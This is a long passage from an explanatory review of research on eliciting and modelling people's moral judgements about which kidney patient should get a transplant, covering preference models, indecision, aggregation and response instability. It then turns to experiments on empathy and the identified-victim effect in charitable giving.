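Cousins and colleagues call the additive model here a logistic classifier. They use "Bradley-Terry" for a variant in which a neural network scores each patient. That variant was only 78 percent accurate in the study with five features.

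### What accuracy shows about process

The additive model predicted real people's choices with an accuracy within one percentage point of the two-stage model's. But half of the interviewees in Keswani and colleagues' study used thresholds or other rules that an additive model can't represent. One likely reason for the small difference in accuracy is that many random pairs are easy. If one patient is better on most of the features that a person cares about, almost any sensible rule will select that patient. Cousins and colleagues also removed the pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had shown repeatedly, because these were not random. The removed pairs included the ones designed to divide people, such as A and B above, so the accuracy figures leave out some of the pairs for which different rules were most likely to select different patients.

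The simulated people show that a model can get the decision process wrong and lose little accuracy. One simulated person gives a point each to the patient who would gain more years, any patient with dependents, and any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise. The two-stage model predicted 76 percent of this person's choices and the additive model 74 percent. The researchers wrote the rules, so they know that the additive model has the process wrong, but this would be hard to tell from its accuracy alone.

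Nobody knows the true rules behind real people's choices. For one participant, the two-stage model learned that having any dependents mattered much more than how many there were, and that extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. These rules are believable, and an additive model could not have found them. But the two-stage model predicted 78 percent of choices correctly and the additive model 76 percent, and each figure varied by 4 or 5 points depending on which answers the researchers held back. Nobody asked the participant whether the rules were right, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still need to test how well people understand and trust such models.

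The feature values in these surveys were random, so a model that predicts 90 percent of someone's held-out choices is unlikely to have missed a feature that often decides them, and it will probably predict well for similar pairs. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The decision tree's 79 percent does not show that people avoid if-then rules, because the tree had only about 230 answers per person to learn from. People also sometimes change their answer when a question is repeated, which limits any model's accuracy.

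The axioms also limit what the models can learn. Someone who tends to choose whichever patient appears on the left violates the assumption that order makes no difference, so a two-stage model can't learn this habit. This makes the model worse at predicting the person's choices, but is useful if the aim is to find the judgement they would endorse on reflection. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe an ideal process, and they leave open whether a model built on them would align an AI with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it.

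### When people would rather not choose

All these models assume that a person picks one of the two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair. The 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

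If people asked for a coin flip only when they had no preference, their choices would have split about evenly between the two patients had they been forced to choose. The more popular patient in each pair would then have received about 77 percent of the forced choices, but the actual figure was 83 percent. If the group that could ask for a coin flip and the group that had to choose were otherwise alike, roughly seven in ten of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient had a choice been required. Many people who asked for a coin flip apparently leaned toward one patient but did not want that preference to decide who got the kidney.

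A survey that forces people to choose between patients can make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Suppose nine out of ten people pick the lighter drinker when forced to choose. To reproduce this, an additive model would have to give each weekly drink a weight of about 2.2. If the same model gave each year of life a weight of 0.10, one drink a week would count as much as 22 years of life, a trade that presumably few participants would accept.

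To model indecision, McElfresh and colleagues gave the coin a score of its own, which competes with the scores for the two patients. They tried five hypotheses about when the coin does well:

- the patients are too similar;
- they are too different;
- both have a weak claim;
- both have a strong claim;
- neither is better on every feature.

Under the hypothesis that people flip a coin when patients are similar, each patient's score is their lead over the other patient, and the coin's score is a fixed threshold. With the invented weights, A's lead is −0.2 and B's is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, the person flips a coin 45 percent of the time. If B would gain 30 years rather than 20, the leads become −1.2 and 1.2, and the person flips a coin 31 percent of the time.

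In a larger survey, each participant judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. A neural network best predicted the answers of 30 of the 106 people who chose a coin flip at least once. The hypothesis that people flip when the patients are similar did best for 29, and the hypothesis that they flip when both patients have a strong claim did best for 22. A standard additive model did best for only five. People seem to choose a coin flip for different reasons, although 20 answers per person are not much evidence for any individual's reason.

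The differences in fit were also small. For the typical participant, the model based on similar patients assigned an average probability of 43 percent to the person's answers, compared with 41 percent for the standard model and 33 percent for guessing. These are geometric averages, converted from the log-likelihoods the researchers report. The neural network assigned 96 percent to the answers it was trained on but only 32 percent to new ones, so for many people it had mostly memorised their answers.

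Among people who had to choose, the two models based on differences between patients beat the standard model by a wider margin, 63 percent to 58. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that these models represent people's decisions better, but the set-up may explain part of the advantage. These models score each patient by their lead over the other, so the gap between the patients counts twice. The researchers also restricted the weights to between −1 and 1. If the standard model had the same limits, it could not make such confident predictions, whether or not anyone had wanted to flip a coin.

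The winner of a vote can depend on how we interpret requests for a coin flip. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose. When people can ask for a coin flip instead, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people ask for the flip. If we count each request as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. Splitting the votes this way is reasonable if the seven people consider X and Y equal, but less so if they lean towards one and think nobody should act on that preference, or if they want someone else to take responsibility.

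### One set of weights for a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, went further and put the public's judgements into an algorithm. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, which features of a patient should count. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour 53, other aspects of health 44 and dependents 18. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

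The researchers then combined the top three attributes into eight patient profiles. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs of profiles, making 8,092 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues pooled these comparisons to give each profile one score. The probability of choosing profile A over profile B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the logarithm of the score in place of the weighted sum.

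| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 0.003 |

The model predicts that 60 percent of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when neither has had cancer (0.103 divided by 0.173). The scores also contain some interactions. Past cancer reduces a young light drinker's score by 76 percent, but a young heavy drinker's by only 65 percent. The two reductions would be equal if the features simply added up in the log odds.

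In a kidney exchange, several sets of swaps are often possible. For example, Carlos and his donor might be able to swap either with Shauna and her donor or with a third pair, but not with both. Two patients get a kidney either way, so an algorithm that only counts transplants ranks both options equally. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach it. The survey did not cover whether, say, two young patients should come before three old ones, so the researchers did not let scores reduce the number of transplants.

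The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each algorithm. The ordinary algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients whatever their profile. The new one matched about as many overall, but it matched patients with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, so knowing how the public ranks the profiles was enough for breaking ties.

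Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants had read about the waiting list rather than about exchanges, and no expert told them what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects. The choice of participants also matters. Keswani and colleagues report that a study by Krütli and colleagues found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs.

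### Combining people who disagree

A pooled score can hide disagreement. In Boerstler and colleagues' survey, answers split almost evenly between patients A and B. A model of the whole group could reproduce this split by giving each patient a probability of about one half of being chosen. But the same split could arise if everyone wavers, or if about half the people firmly choose A and the rest firmly choose B. If the population is divided, the weights fitted to the group may not describe anyone in it.

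The best-known attempt to model the moral judgements of a large and divided public concerns self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad et al. (2018) asked people whether a car should harm its passengers or pedestrians, and varied who the passengers and pedestrians were. Keswani et al. report that Kim et al. and Noothigattu et al. used the answers to train models that predict the judgements of individuals and groups, and cite Kim et al. among the studies in which such models did poorly on difficult dilemmas. A very large sample shows more precisely what people think, but it does not settle how to combine their views when they disagree.

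According to Boerstler and colleagues, Feffer and colleagues (2023) raise concerns about fairness and stability when researchers combine the moral preferences of a varied population. An invented example shows how both problems can arise from averaging people's weights. Suppose 70 percent of people care only about years of life and 30 percent only about waiting time, each with a weight of 1 per step. The averaged model gives years of life a weight of 0.7 and waiting time a weight of 0.3. The two groups disagree whenever one patient leads on years and the other leads on waiting. If each lead can be one, two or three steps, there are nine such cases. The model's choice matches the minority's in only one of them (11 percent), where one patient leads by three steps on waiting and the other by one step on years (0.9 against 0.7).

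The minority could also exaggerate by answering as though waiting had a weight of 10. That would raise the average for waiting to 3, and the minority would win all nine disputes. The majority would then have a reason to exaggerate too, and the weights would no longer describe people's actual views.

An alternative is to pick one person at random for each decision and follow that person's model, which would let the minority decide 30 percent of the disputes on average. McElfresh and colleagues used this method to predict a group's answers, with a separate model for each of 100 people. When people could choose a coin flip as their answer, the method did worse than the best single model for everyone, perhaps because each personal model was based on only 20 answers.

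In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objected that the earlier algorithm always puts a young light drinker ahead of a young heavy drinker, although some participants had chosen the heavy drinker. She used the same survey answers to estimate how weights vary across the population. Each time a patient and donor join the simulated exchange, her algorithm randomly draws a new set of weights and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. As before, the scores only break ties between equally large sets of transplants.

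Freedman compared the algorithms using the weights drawn for each donor, which ranked the eight patient profiles from first to eighth. She checked where the patient who received the donor's kidney fell in that ranking. Her algorithm achieved better average ranks than both the one with fixed scores and the one with no priorities, without reducing the number of patients it could match. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the algorithm maximised scores based on the same weights that determined the ranks. Because the weights are drawn at random, two patients with identical profiles and equally good matches can fare differently if the algorithm draws different weights for their potential donors.

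## How far answers change when the question is repeated

Freedman's algorithm allows weights to differ between people, but one person's weights may also differ from day to day. A survey that asks every question once cannot detect this. Boerstler and colleagues therefore invited people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers randomly swapped the patients between left and right and reordered the features to make participants less likely to recognise these pairs. Many people dropped out, and the analysis covers the 19 people in the four-feature study and the 52 in the five-feature study who gave at least 300 answers.

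### The same two patients, up to twenty times

*Response instability* is the share of times a person departs from their usual answer to a question. Someone who sees a pair 20 times and chooses A 16 times has an instability of 20 percent.

In each study, the researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. Average instability on the easy pairs was 1 percent or less. On the pairs that did divide people, it was 10 to 14 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 percent.

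The pair from the start, in which A has waited longer and has a dependent while B would gain ten more years, was one of the divisive ones. Participants saw it twice per session, and their average instability was 13.6 percent. Fifteen people chose the same patient every time, and four each split their choices almost evenly. If everyone had flipped a coin at each of 20 showings, average instability would have been about 41 percent. The near-even split in the total (52.9 percent for A) therefore comes mostly from disagreement between people, and much less from individuals changing their answers.

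### Close calls

Careless clicking is probably not the main cause of the changed answers. In the five-feature study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time on any repeated pair. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds for A and B, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

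Difficulty was a better predictor. To measure it, Boerstler and colleagues fitted an additive model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. With the weights invented earlier, the gap between A and B is 0.2. The gap is 2.8 for one of the easy pairs, in which one patient would gain 20 years, has two dependents and has waited 5 years, while the other would gain 5 years, has no dependents and has waited 3. On the divisive pairs, people were more stable when their own gap was wider (a correlation of 0.43). The researchers had rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, so this correlation does not simply reflect the smaller weights that result from fitting a model to inconsistent answers. The number of features on which the patients differ mattered little, since the two patients in the easy pair differ on all five.

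An additive model with constant weights would predict the same pattern, because its probabilities move closer to one half as the gap narrows. People could therefore change their answers to close calls even if their priorities stayed the same. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person may be indifferent between two patients, in which case picking A on Monday and B on Tuesday is not inconsistent.

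### Whether the weights change too

To find out whether people's priorities change, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the five-feature study, logistic models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 83 percent of pairs on average, compared with 78 percent for models of two different people. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated a decision-maker who always applied the same strict ranking of features. Models fitted to different sessions of this decision-maker's answers made the same prediction for only 89 percent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule.

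Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 89 to 83 as evidence that people change how they decide, but the invented person answers without any noise, and a real person with constant weights and some noise in their answers would also fall short of 89. The small difference between 83 and 78 is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more precise than models of a single session. People probably agree with themselves more than these two figures suggest.

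Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version for *Moral Change or Noise?*, with eight patient features and up to five sessions, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Average response instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent across the six repeated pairs. It was lowest when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and higher when each patient had the same number of advantages.

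They also measured *model instability*, which is disagreement between models fitted to the same person's answers on different days. They fitted a logistic model to each session, used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree on 80 percent of pairs and chance would produce 50 percent, the stability score is 0.6, which is the 30 points above chance divided by the 50 points between chance and perfect agreement. Scores fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time explains very little of the disagreement.

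### Simpler rules or random answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues suspected that different people change in different ways. They divided participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable responses | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable responses | 55 people | 153 people |

The researchers then estimated how many features each person relied on in each session, using entropy, which is 0 if one feature has all the importance in the fitted model and about 2.1 if all eight share it equally. In the two groups with stable responses, entropy fell from session to session and the most important feature gained importance. The researchers conclude that these people simplified their rules. In the group that was unstable on both measures, entropy stayed high and the importance of individual features changed a lot. The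 researchers suggest that these people may have treated each pair separately or answered partly at random. This group also answered faster than the 55 people whose responses were unstable but whose models were stable.

The data support this division only weakly. The people who supposedly simplified changed their answers to repeated pairs least, so simplification cannot explain most of the changed answers. Falling entropy may not be evidence of simplification either. When someone answers partly at random, chance patterns in 60 answers cause the fitted model to give some weight to features the person ignores, which makes the model more complicated than the person's rule. Someone who kept the same rule but applied it more consistently each time would therefore appear to have simplified it.

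The evidence for real change in the least stable group has a similar problem. The researchers added up the squared changes in feature importance from one session to the next and found that the total correlated strongly with time (0.74). But such a total can never fall, and errors in estimating the weights add to it at every step. Simulating a person with constant weights and noisy answers would show how much the total rises without any change of mind.

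### What instability does to predictions

Unstable participants' answers were also harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, a language model that the researchers trained on half of everyone's answers.

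Some difference was inevitable, so whether the errors grow is more informative. If a person's priorities drift, a model trained on the first session should get steadily worse, whereas noise should make it about equally bad throughout. In the least stable group, errors grew significantly in three of four tests. But for models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies a rise of only about 4 points between the first ten and last ten questions of the later sessions. The gap between the least and most stable groups was already at least 10 points when those sessions began. Over a week or so, drift therefore seems to matter less than noise or rules too complicated to learn from 60 answers.

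### Do people change their answers for reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for reasons why people's answers change. They asked 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked again about a week later. On average, 14 percent of answers moved from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, ranging from 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas.

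These numbers resemble the ones for kidney patients but measure something different. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will conflict 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). For patients A and B, the average and spread of instability imply that about one in five pairs of answers from the same person would conflict. That is somewhat more than for the average dilemma, but the dilemmas had a neutral midpoint, so people could change their answer without reversing it.

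A week after the second round, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time. Answers that had reversed between the first two rounds had nearly five times the odds of reversing again, whereas an answer changed for a good reason should usually stay changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the scenarios or discussing them. Those who said yes accounted for only 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not reverse their answers more often.

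This is good evidence against the idea that most reversals come from reflection, though people may forget a reason or fail to notice it. The pattern also extends beyond stories about sacrificing people. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to two general questionnaires about morality, and reasons again did not easily explain the changes.

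### Telling people what they value

People's answers can also change because someone tells them what their values are. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave participants a random statement about their priorities and said it was an assessment by an AI or by "expert psychologists". Participants then chose between two kidney patients in each of 20 pairs, where one patient would live longer and the other had more dependent children. The table shows the average percentage of choices that favoured the patient who would live longer, in studies of 322 and 369 people.

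| Message to participants | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45 | 40 |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56 | 45 |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | – | 60 |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40 | 42 |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | – | 42 |

Only the assessment about life expectancy attributed to psychologists clearly changed people's choices (p < 0.001). The AI version shifted choices in the same direction in both studies, but not significantly (p = 0.056 and 0.15), and its effect in the later study was no larger than the difference between the two groups that received no assessment. Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no detectable effect with either source. In a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were across four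 studies, but those studies tested advice about a decision rather than descriptions of the person making it.

In another study, Chan and colleagues let 91 people judge ten pairs before showing them the AI's assessment, and the assessment had no effect on their next ten choices. The researchers suspect that these people had already settled on a rule. If so, a system that shows users its guess about their values too early could influence the answers it then learns from. If someone gives more weight to life expectancy because of a made-up test result, the change did not come from reflection, even if it lasts.

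### When an algorithm picks the next question

Asking the same people the same questions many times is expensive, and many researchers would rather ask fewer questions. *Active learning* reduces the number needed by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose someone's answers so far suggest that they value one dependent about as much as five years of life. The algorithm might then pair a patient who has a dependent with one who would gain five more years, because either answer would sharpen the estimate. A pair in which the person clearly favours one patient would add little information. But people answer the most informative questions, the close calls, least consistently.

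Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test whether active learning still beats choosing questions at random under these conditions. They compared two active methods with random choice over up to 50 questions.

Whether the active methods outperformed random questions depended on the source of the noise. In some simulations, a person's weights stayed constant but random error affected each answer, so answers to close calls varied most. The better of the two active methods still learned faster than random questions. In other simulations, the weights themselves varied randomly from one question to the next, and in most cases neither active method had an advantage.

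A lasting change of mind could be worse. When simulated people switched to new weights partway through, the better of the two active methods recovered within about 20 questions if patients were described by five features. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer reflected the person's priorities. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the algorithm assumed an additive model.

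Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should find out what kind of instability to expect before they use active learning. Researchers can't yet tell from the repeated surveys, because constant weights with noisy answers would produce many of the same changed answers as weights that vary from day to day.

### Which answers to fit

Suppose two people judge patients A and B once in each of ten sessions and answer as follows:

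- First person: A A A A B B B B B B
- Second person: B A B B A B A B A B

Both people chose B six times, so both have a response instability of 40 percent, and a model that ignores the order of their answers would give each a 0.6 probability of choosing B. That may be the best possible estimate for the second person. The first person seems to have changed her mind after the fourth session, so a model of her current view should use only her last six answers.

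A participant's later answers are not clearly better than her earlier ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues point out that people who come to rely on fewer features may be tired, or may have worked out what they care about by making many choices. If she is tired, a model should follow her early answers, from when she still considered everything, but if she has worked out her view, it should follow the later ones. They conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so surveys need to collect people's reasons as well.

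Noise should make two answers from the same session conflict about as often as two from different weeks, while a real change of mind should make those from different weeks conflict more often. Participants in the larger kidney survey and the five-feature study saw the repeated pairs twice per session, so researchers could make this comparison with existing data. To test for fatigue, they could show a pair at the beginning of some sessions and at the end of others. If the first person chooses B only at the end of a session and goes back to A the next morning, she was probably tired.

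To test for reflection, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their judgements between sessions. Researchers could give these arguments to a random half of participants and check whether that half changes its answers more and whether the changes last. But the made-up psychological assessments influenced people's answers too, so researchers should also tell participants what may have influenced them and ask which of their conflicting answers they stand by. Researchers can then test each participant's explanation on other pairs, as they could with P13's, and repeat the test a month later.

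## Experiments on stories and identified patients

Chan and colleagues shifted some people's choices between kidney patients by telling those people about their own values. A story about one of the patients could also shift choices. The experiment closest to this question, reported in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, Klein and colleagues, 1995), involves a waiting list. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. Treatment could ease her pain but not save her. The psychologist Paul Bloom adds in a talk, the Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), that Sheri would die before her turn came, because other children had waited longer and needed the treatment more.

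### Moving Sheri up the list

Before the interview, the researchers asked some participants to "imagine how the child feels" and others to "take an objective perspective", in the wording of *Against Empathy*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's book. Participants could then move Sheri ahead of the other children. About three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings did so, compared with one-third of those who had tried to be objective, according to a passage from the book in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016).

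That is a very large difference for one instruction to make. Both groups heard the same interview, so extra facts about Sheri can't explain it. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of her story, because everyone heard the interview before deciding and there were no interviews with the other children. The one-third who moved Sheri despite trying to be objective may have responded to her story, or they may have thought the list was unfair to begin with.

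In another experiment in the same paper, Batson and colleagues had participants act as supervisors who assigned workers to tasks, and asked them about fairness. Participants who had been led to feel empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Those who did agreed with the other participants that favouring someone was less fair and less moral, so empathy had changed their behaviour but apparently not their moral judgement.

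Instructions to take someone's perspective do not always change behaviour. When 476 people could split 10 euros with a stranger either evenly or 8 to 2 in their own favour, such an instruction made them feel more empathy but did not change how they split the money. Sheri's case may differ because the participants gave up nothing by helping her, while the other children on the list lost out.

Empathy can also make people less inclined to prolong a patient's life. Jenkins (2019), in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, described a person in extreme pain after an accident and asked whether it would be better for that person to be rescued or to die. In one of the three experiments, some participants took a close perspective on the victim and others a distant one. People who felt more empathy leaned more towards letting the person die. If a kidney patient's story is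 mainly about suffering, the judge may care more about ending the suffering and less about adding years, and these aims will sometimes favour different patients.

Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, cite Batson's work to warn health professionals that care guided by empathy can give some patients more attention than others. They acknowledge that their case for such disadvantages is partly theoretical. A nurse who spends an extra half hour with one patient also knows much more about the other patients than Batson's participants knew about the children ahead of Sheri.

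### Four meanings of "identified"

Sheri had a name, a voice and a story, and she was one particular child. Psychologists use the term *identified-victim effect* for people's greater willingness to help a particular person than to help anonymous or "statistical" victims. Experiments on it often change several things at once. At least four need separate tests:

| What makes the patient special | A comparison that isolates it |
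|---|---|
| Being a determinate person | Someone already selected against someone not yet selected, with no details about either |
| Having a name or picture | One named child with a photograph against one anonymous child |
| Being alone | One named child against several named children |
| Having a story | The same facts told as a story and as plain information |

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested the first difference by asking people to donate towards a house for a needy family. The forum essay *Why Don’t People Help Others More?* explains that people gave more when they read that the charity had already selected the family than when they read that it would select one later, although neither group learned anything about who the family was. A survey about patients A and B is likewise about two particular people, even if it identifies them only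 by letter, whereas a question about how to rank future patients is not about anyone in particular.

*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) had earlier used hypothetical risks to test four possible reasons why people care more about identified victims than statistical ones. An identified victim may be more vivid, or more certain to suffer. People may also judge an identified victim's case after the event but a statistical victim's case before it. Finally, people may care about the proportion of a group that they can save. Saving two people out of two saves everyone at risk, but saving two out of 1,000 leaves 998 in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein found support only for the explanation based on proportions. When people consider one patient alone, that patient is the whole group, so helping the patient helps everyone in it.

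### One child, five children

Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, separated names and pictures from the number of victims. They reanalysed the answers of 168 people in Bonn who had said how much they would give to African children in danger of starvation. Each participant read about either one child or five, and the children either had names and photographs or remained anonymous. The average hypothetical donations, in euros, were:

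| | One child | Five children |
|---|---|---|
| Names and photographs | 64 | 35 |
| Anonymous | 33 | 51 |

A name and photograph almost doubled the average donation to a single child but did not raise the average for a group of five. These averages depend heavily on a few people who promised very large sums. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of those sums, the name and photograph still raised donations to one child (from 2.15 to 3.22) and made almost no difference for five (2.74 and 2.72).

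Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, found the same pattern with sick children in Israel who needed an expensive treatment. Some participants could contribute to one child and others to a group of eight, and the total cost was the same. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports that contributions to single children far exceeded contributions to the group, even though the group included some of the same children. The difference appeared only when participants saw each child's name, age and photograph.

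Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether donations start to decline with the second child. In their first experiment, 208 Swedish students read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both, and could promise up to 70 kronor. Students who read about one child promised 37.7 kronor on average, and those who read about both promised 26.3, which is 30 percent less. In a second experiment, 168 students could give away real money they had just earned, and the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, a drop of 12 percent. This difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that donations cannot rise with a second child. In a third experiment, 107 students made real decisions about one, two and eight children. The average fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two, a drop of 6 percent.

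The drop was therefore much smaller when students gave real money. But even a small drop is odd if donors care about how much good they do, because the second child also needs food. Västfjäll and colleagues call this *compassion fade* and attribute it to weaker feelings towards groups. In the experiments with one or two children, students who read about a single child felt better about donating, and this statistically accounted for the difference in donations. The students who gave real money rated their feelings after deciding how much to give, so giving more may have made them feel better.

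Similarly, people judge wrongdoing more severely when it has a single victim, and feelings don't explain this effect either. In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016) told 127 people about a dentist who postpones appointments with patients in pain to go fishing. Participants thought each patient deserved about $2,560 in compensation if there was only one, $980 if there were three, and $1,440 if there were ten. They also supported stronger sanctions against the dentist when there was only one patient. Yet their sympathy and anger hardly differed with the number of patients, and none of the patients had a name or photograph. Participants may have thought that the dentist could easily have treated one patient before leaving, but not ten. In a second story, about a negligent financial adviser, the harm was equally easy to avoid however many clients he had, and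 people still judged it more severely when there was only one.

*Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) reports experiments on how mood affects giving to sick children. In the main one, 197 students watched sad, neutral or happy videos and then read an appeal for children who needed an expensive drug. The appeal either described Dan, a three-year-old, with a photograph, or referred to sick children in general. After sad videos, students gave an average of 5.06 shekels for Dan and 2.86 for children in general, and the gap was similar after neutral videos. After happy videos, they gave 4.44 for Dan and 5.64 for children in general. The difference was not significant for any single mood, but it was when the researchers combined the sad and neutral groups (p = 0.014), for which they had predicted the same result. If this result holds up, whether a photograph helps a patient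 could depend on what the person judging the case had been watching.

### Rokia against the statistics

The most famous experiment on the identified-victim effect varied much more than whether the victim was named. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 for a survey and then asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. On average, people who read about a girl named Rokia gave $2.38, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

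The low figure for the combined appeal suggests that statistics can weaken a story. Small and colleagues thought that numbers interfere with sympathy. Dickert and colleagues discuss another explanation, that the statistics make a donation seem too small to matter. A reader who learns that millions are hungry may still feel for Rokia but doubt that five dollars will change much.

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the two basic appeals differed in several ways. Only Rokia's appeal had a photograph and explained how the money would help. It also told a story about a child, while the statistical appeal used bullet points and covered adults as well as children. The experiment therefore shows that one appeal raised more money than the other, but not which difference was responsible.

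Hart and colleagues tried to remove these differences. In their first study, 924 Americans read a fictional charity's appeal about one struggling single mother, five, millions, or one together with the millions. Half of the appeals were about the United States and half about Kenya. A professional designer gave all the appeals the same style, and each explained what the mothers and their children lacked. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, and reported their feelings, their willingness to volunteer and their support for laws to help single mothers. In the second study, 1,085 people read about one person or read statistics, with no picture, a photograph of one person or a map of poverty. Neither study found a significant difference between one victim and many.

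These studies were large enough to detect a big effect. The first had up to 230 people for each number of mothers, which gave it roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a $3.60 difference in the average donation. A difference proportional to Rokia's advantage over the statistics would have been about $12. However, Hart and colleagues' participants were deciding about money they would probably never win, which may have made them less careful about the amount. Dickert and colleagues also ran an experiment with real donations, in which 168 people in Oregon saw one needy child with or without a name and picture, and with or without background statistics. Average donations ranged only from $2.62 to $3.26, and the highest was for the anonymous child without statistics.

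### The average effect

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw an identified victim would be more helpful than one who didn't about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The effect was larger when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph, who was not to blame for being in need.

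A researcher would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small. Dickert and colleagues had about 42 people for each version of their appeals, enough to detect an effect six times as large. Many small experiments will therefore find nothing even if the effect is real, and those that do find an effect will usually overestimate its size. If journals prefer positive results, the average effect in published studies will also be too large.

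Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs of such publication bias. They also ran a preregistered replication of two of Small and colleagues' experiments, with 1,004 people. Identification explained none of the variation in donations, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.3 percent. The top of this interval corresponds to a correlation of 0.055, so the replication rules out a difference close to the original, at least for the hypothetical donations it used, but narrowly fails to rule out Lee and Feeley's tiny average effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that people may be insensitive to the number of victims, giving about as much for one as for millions.

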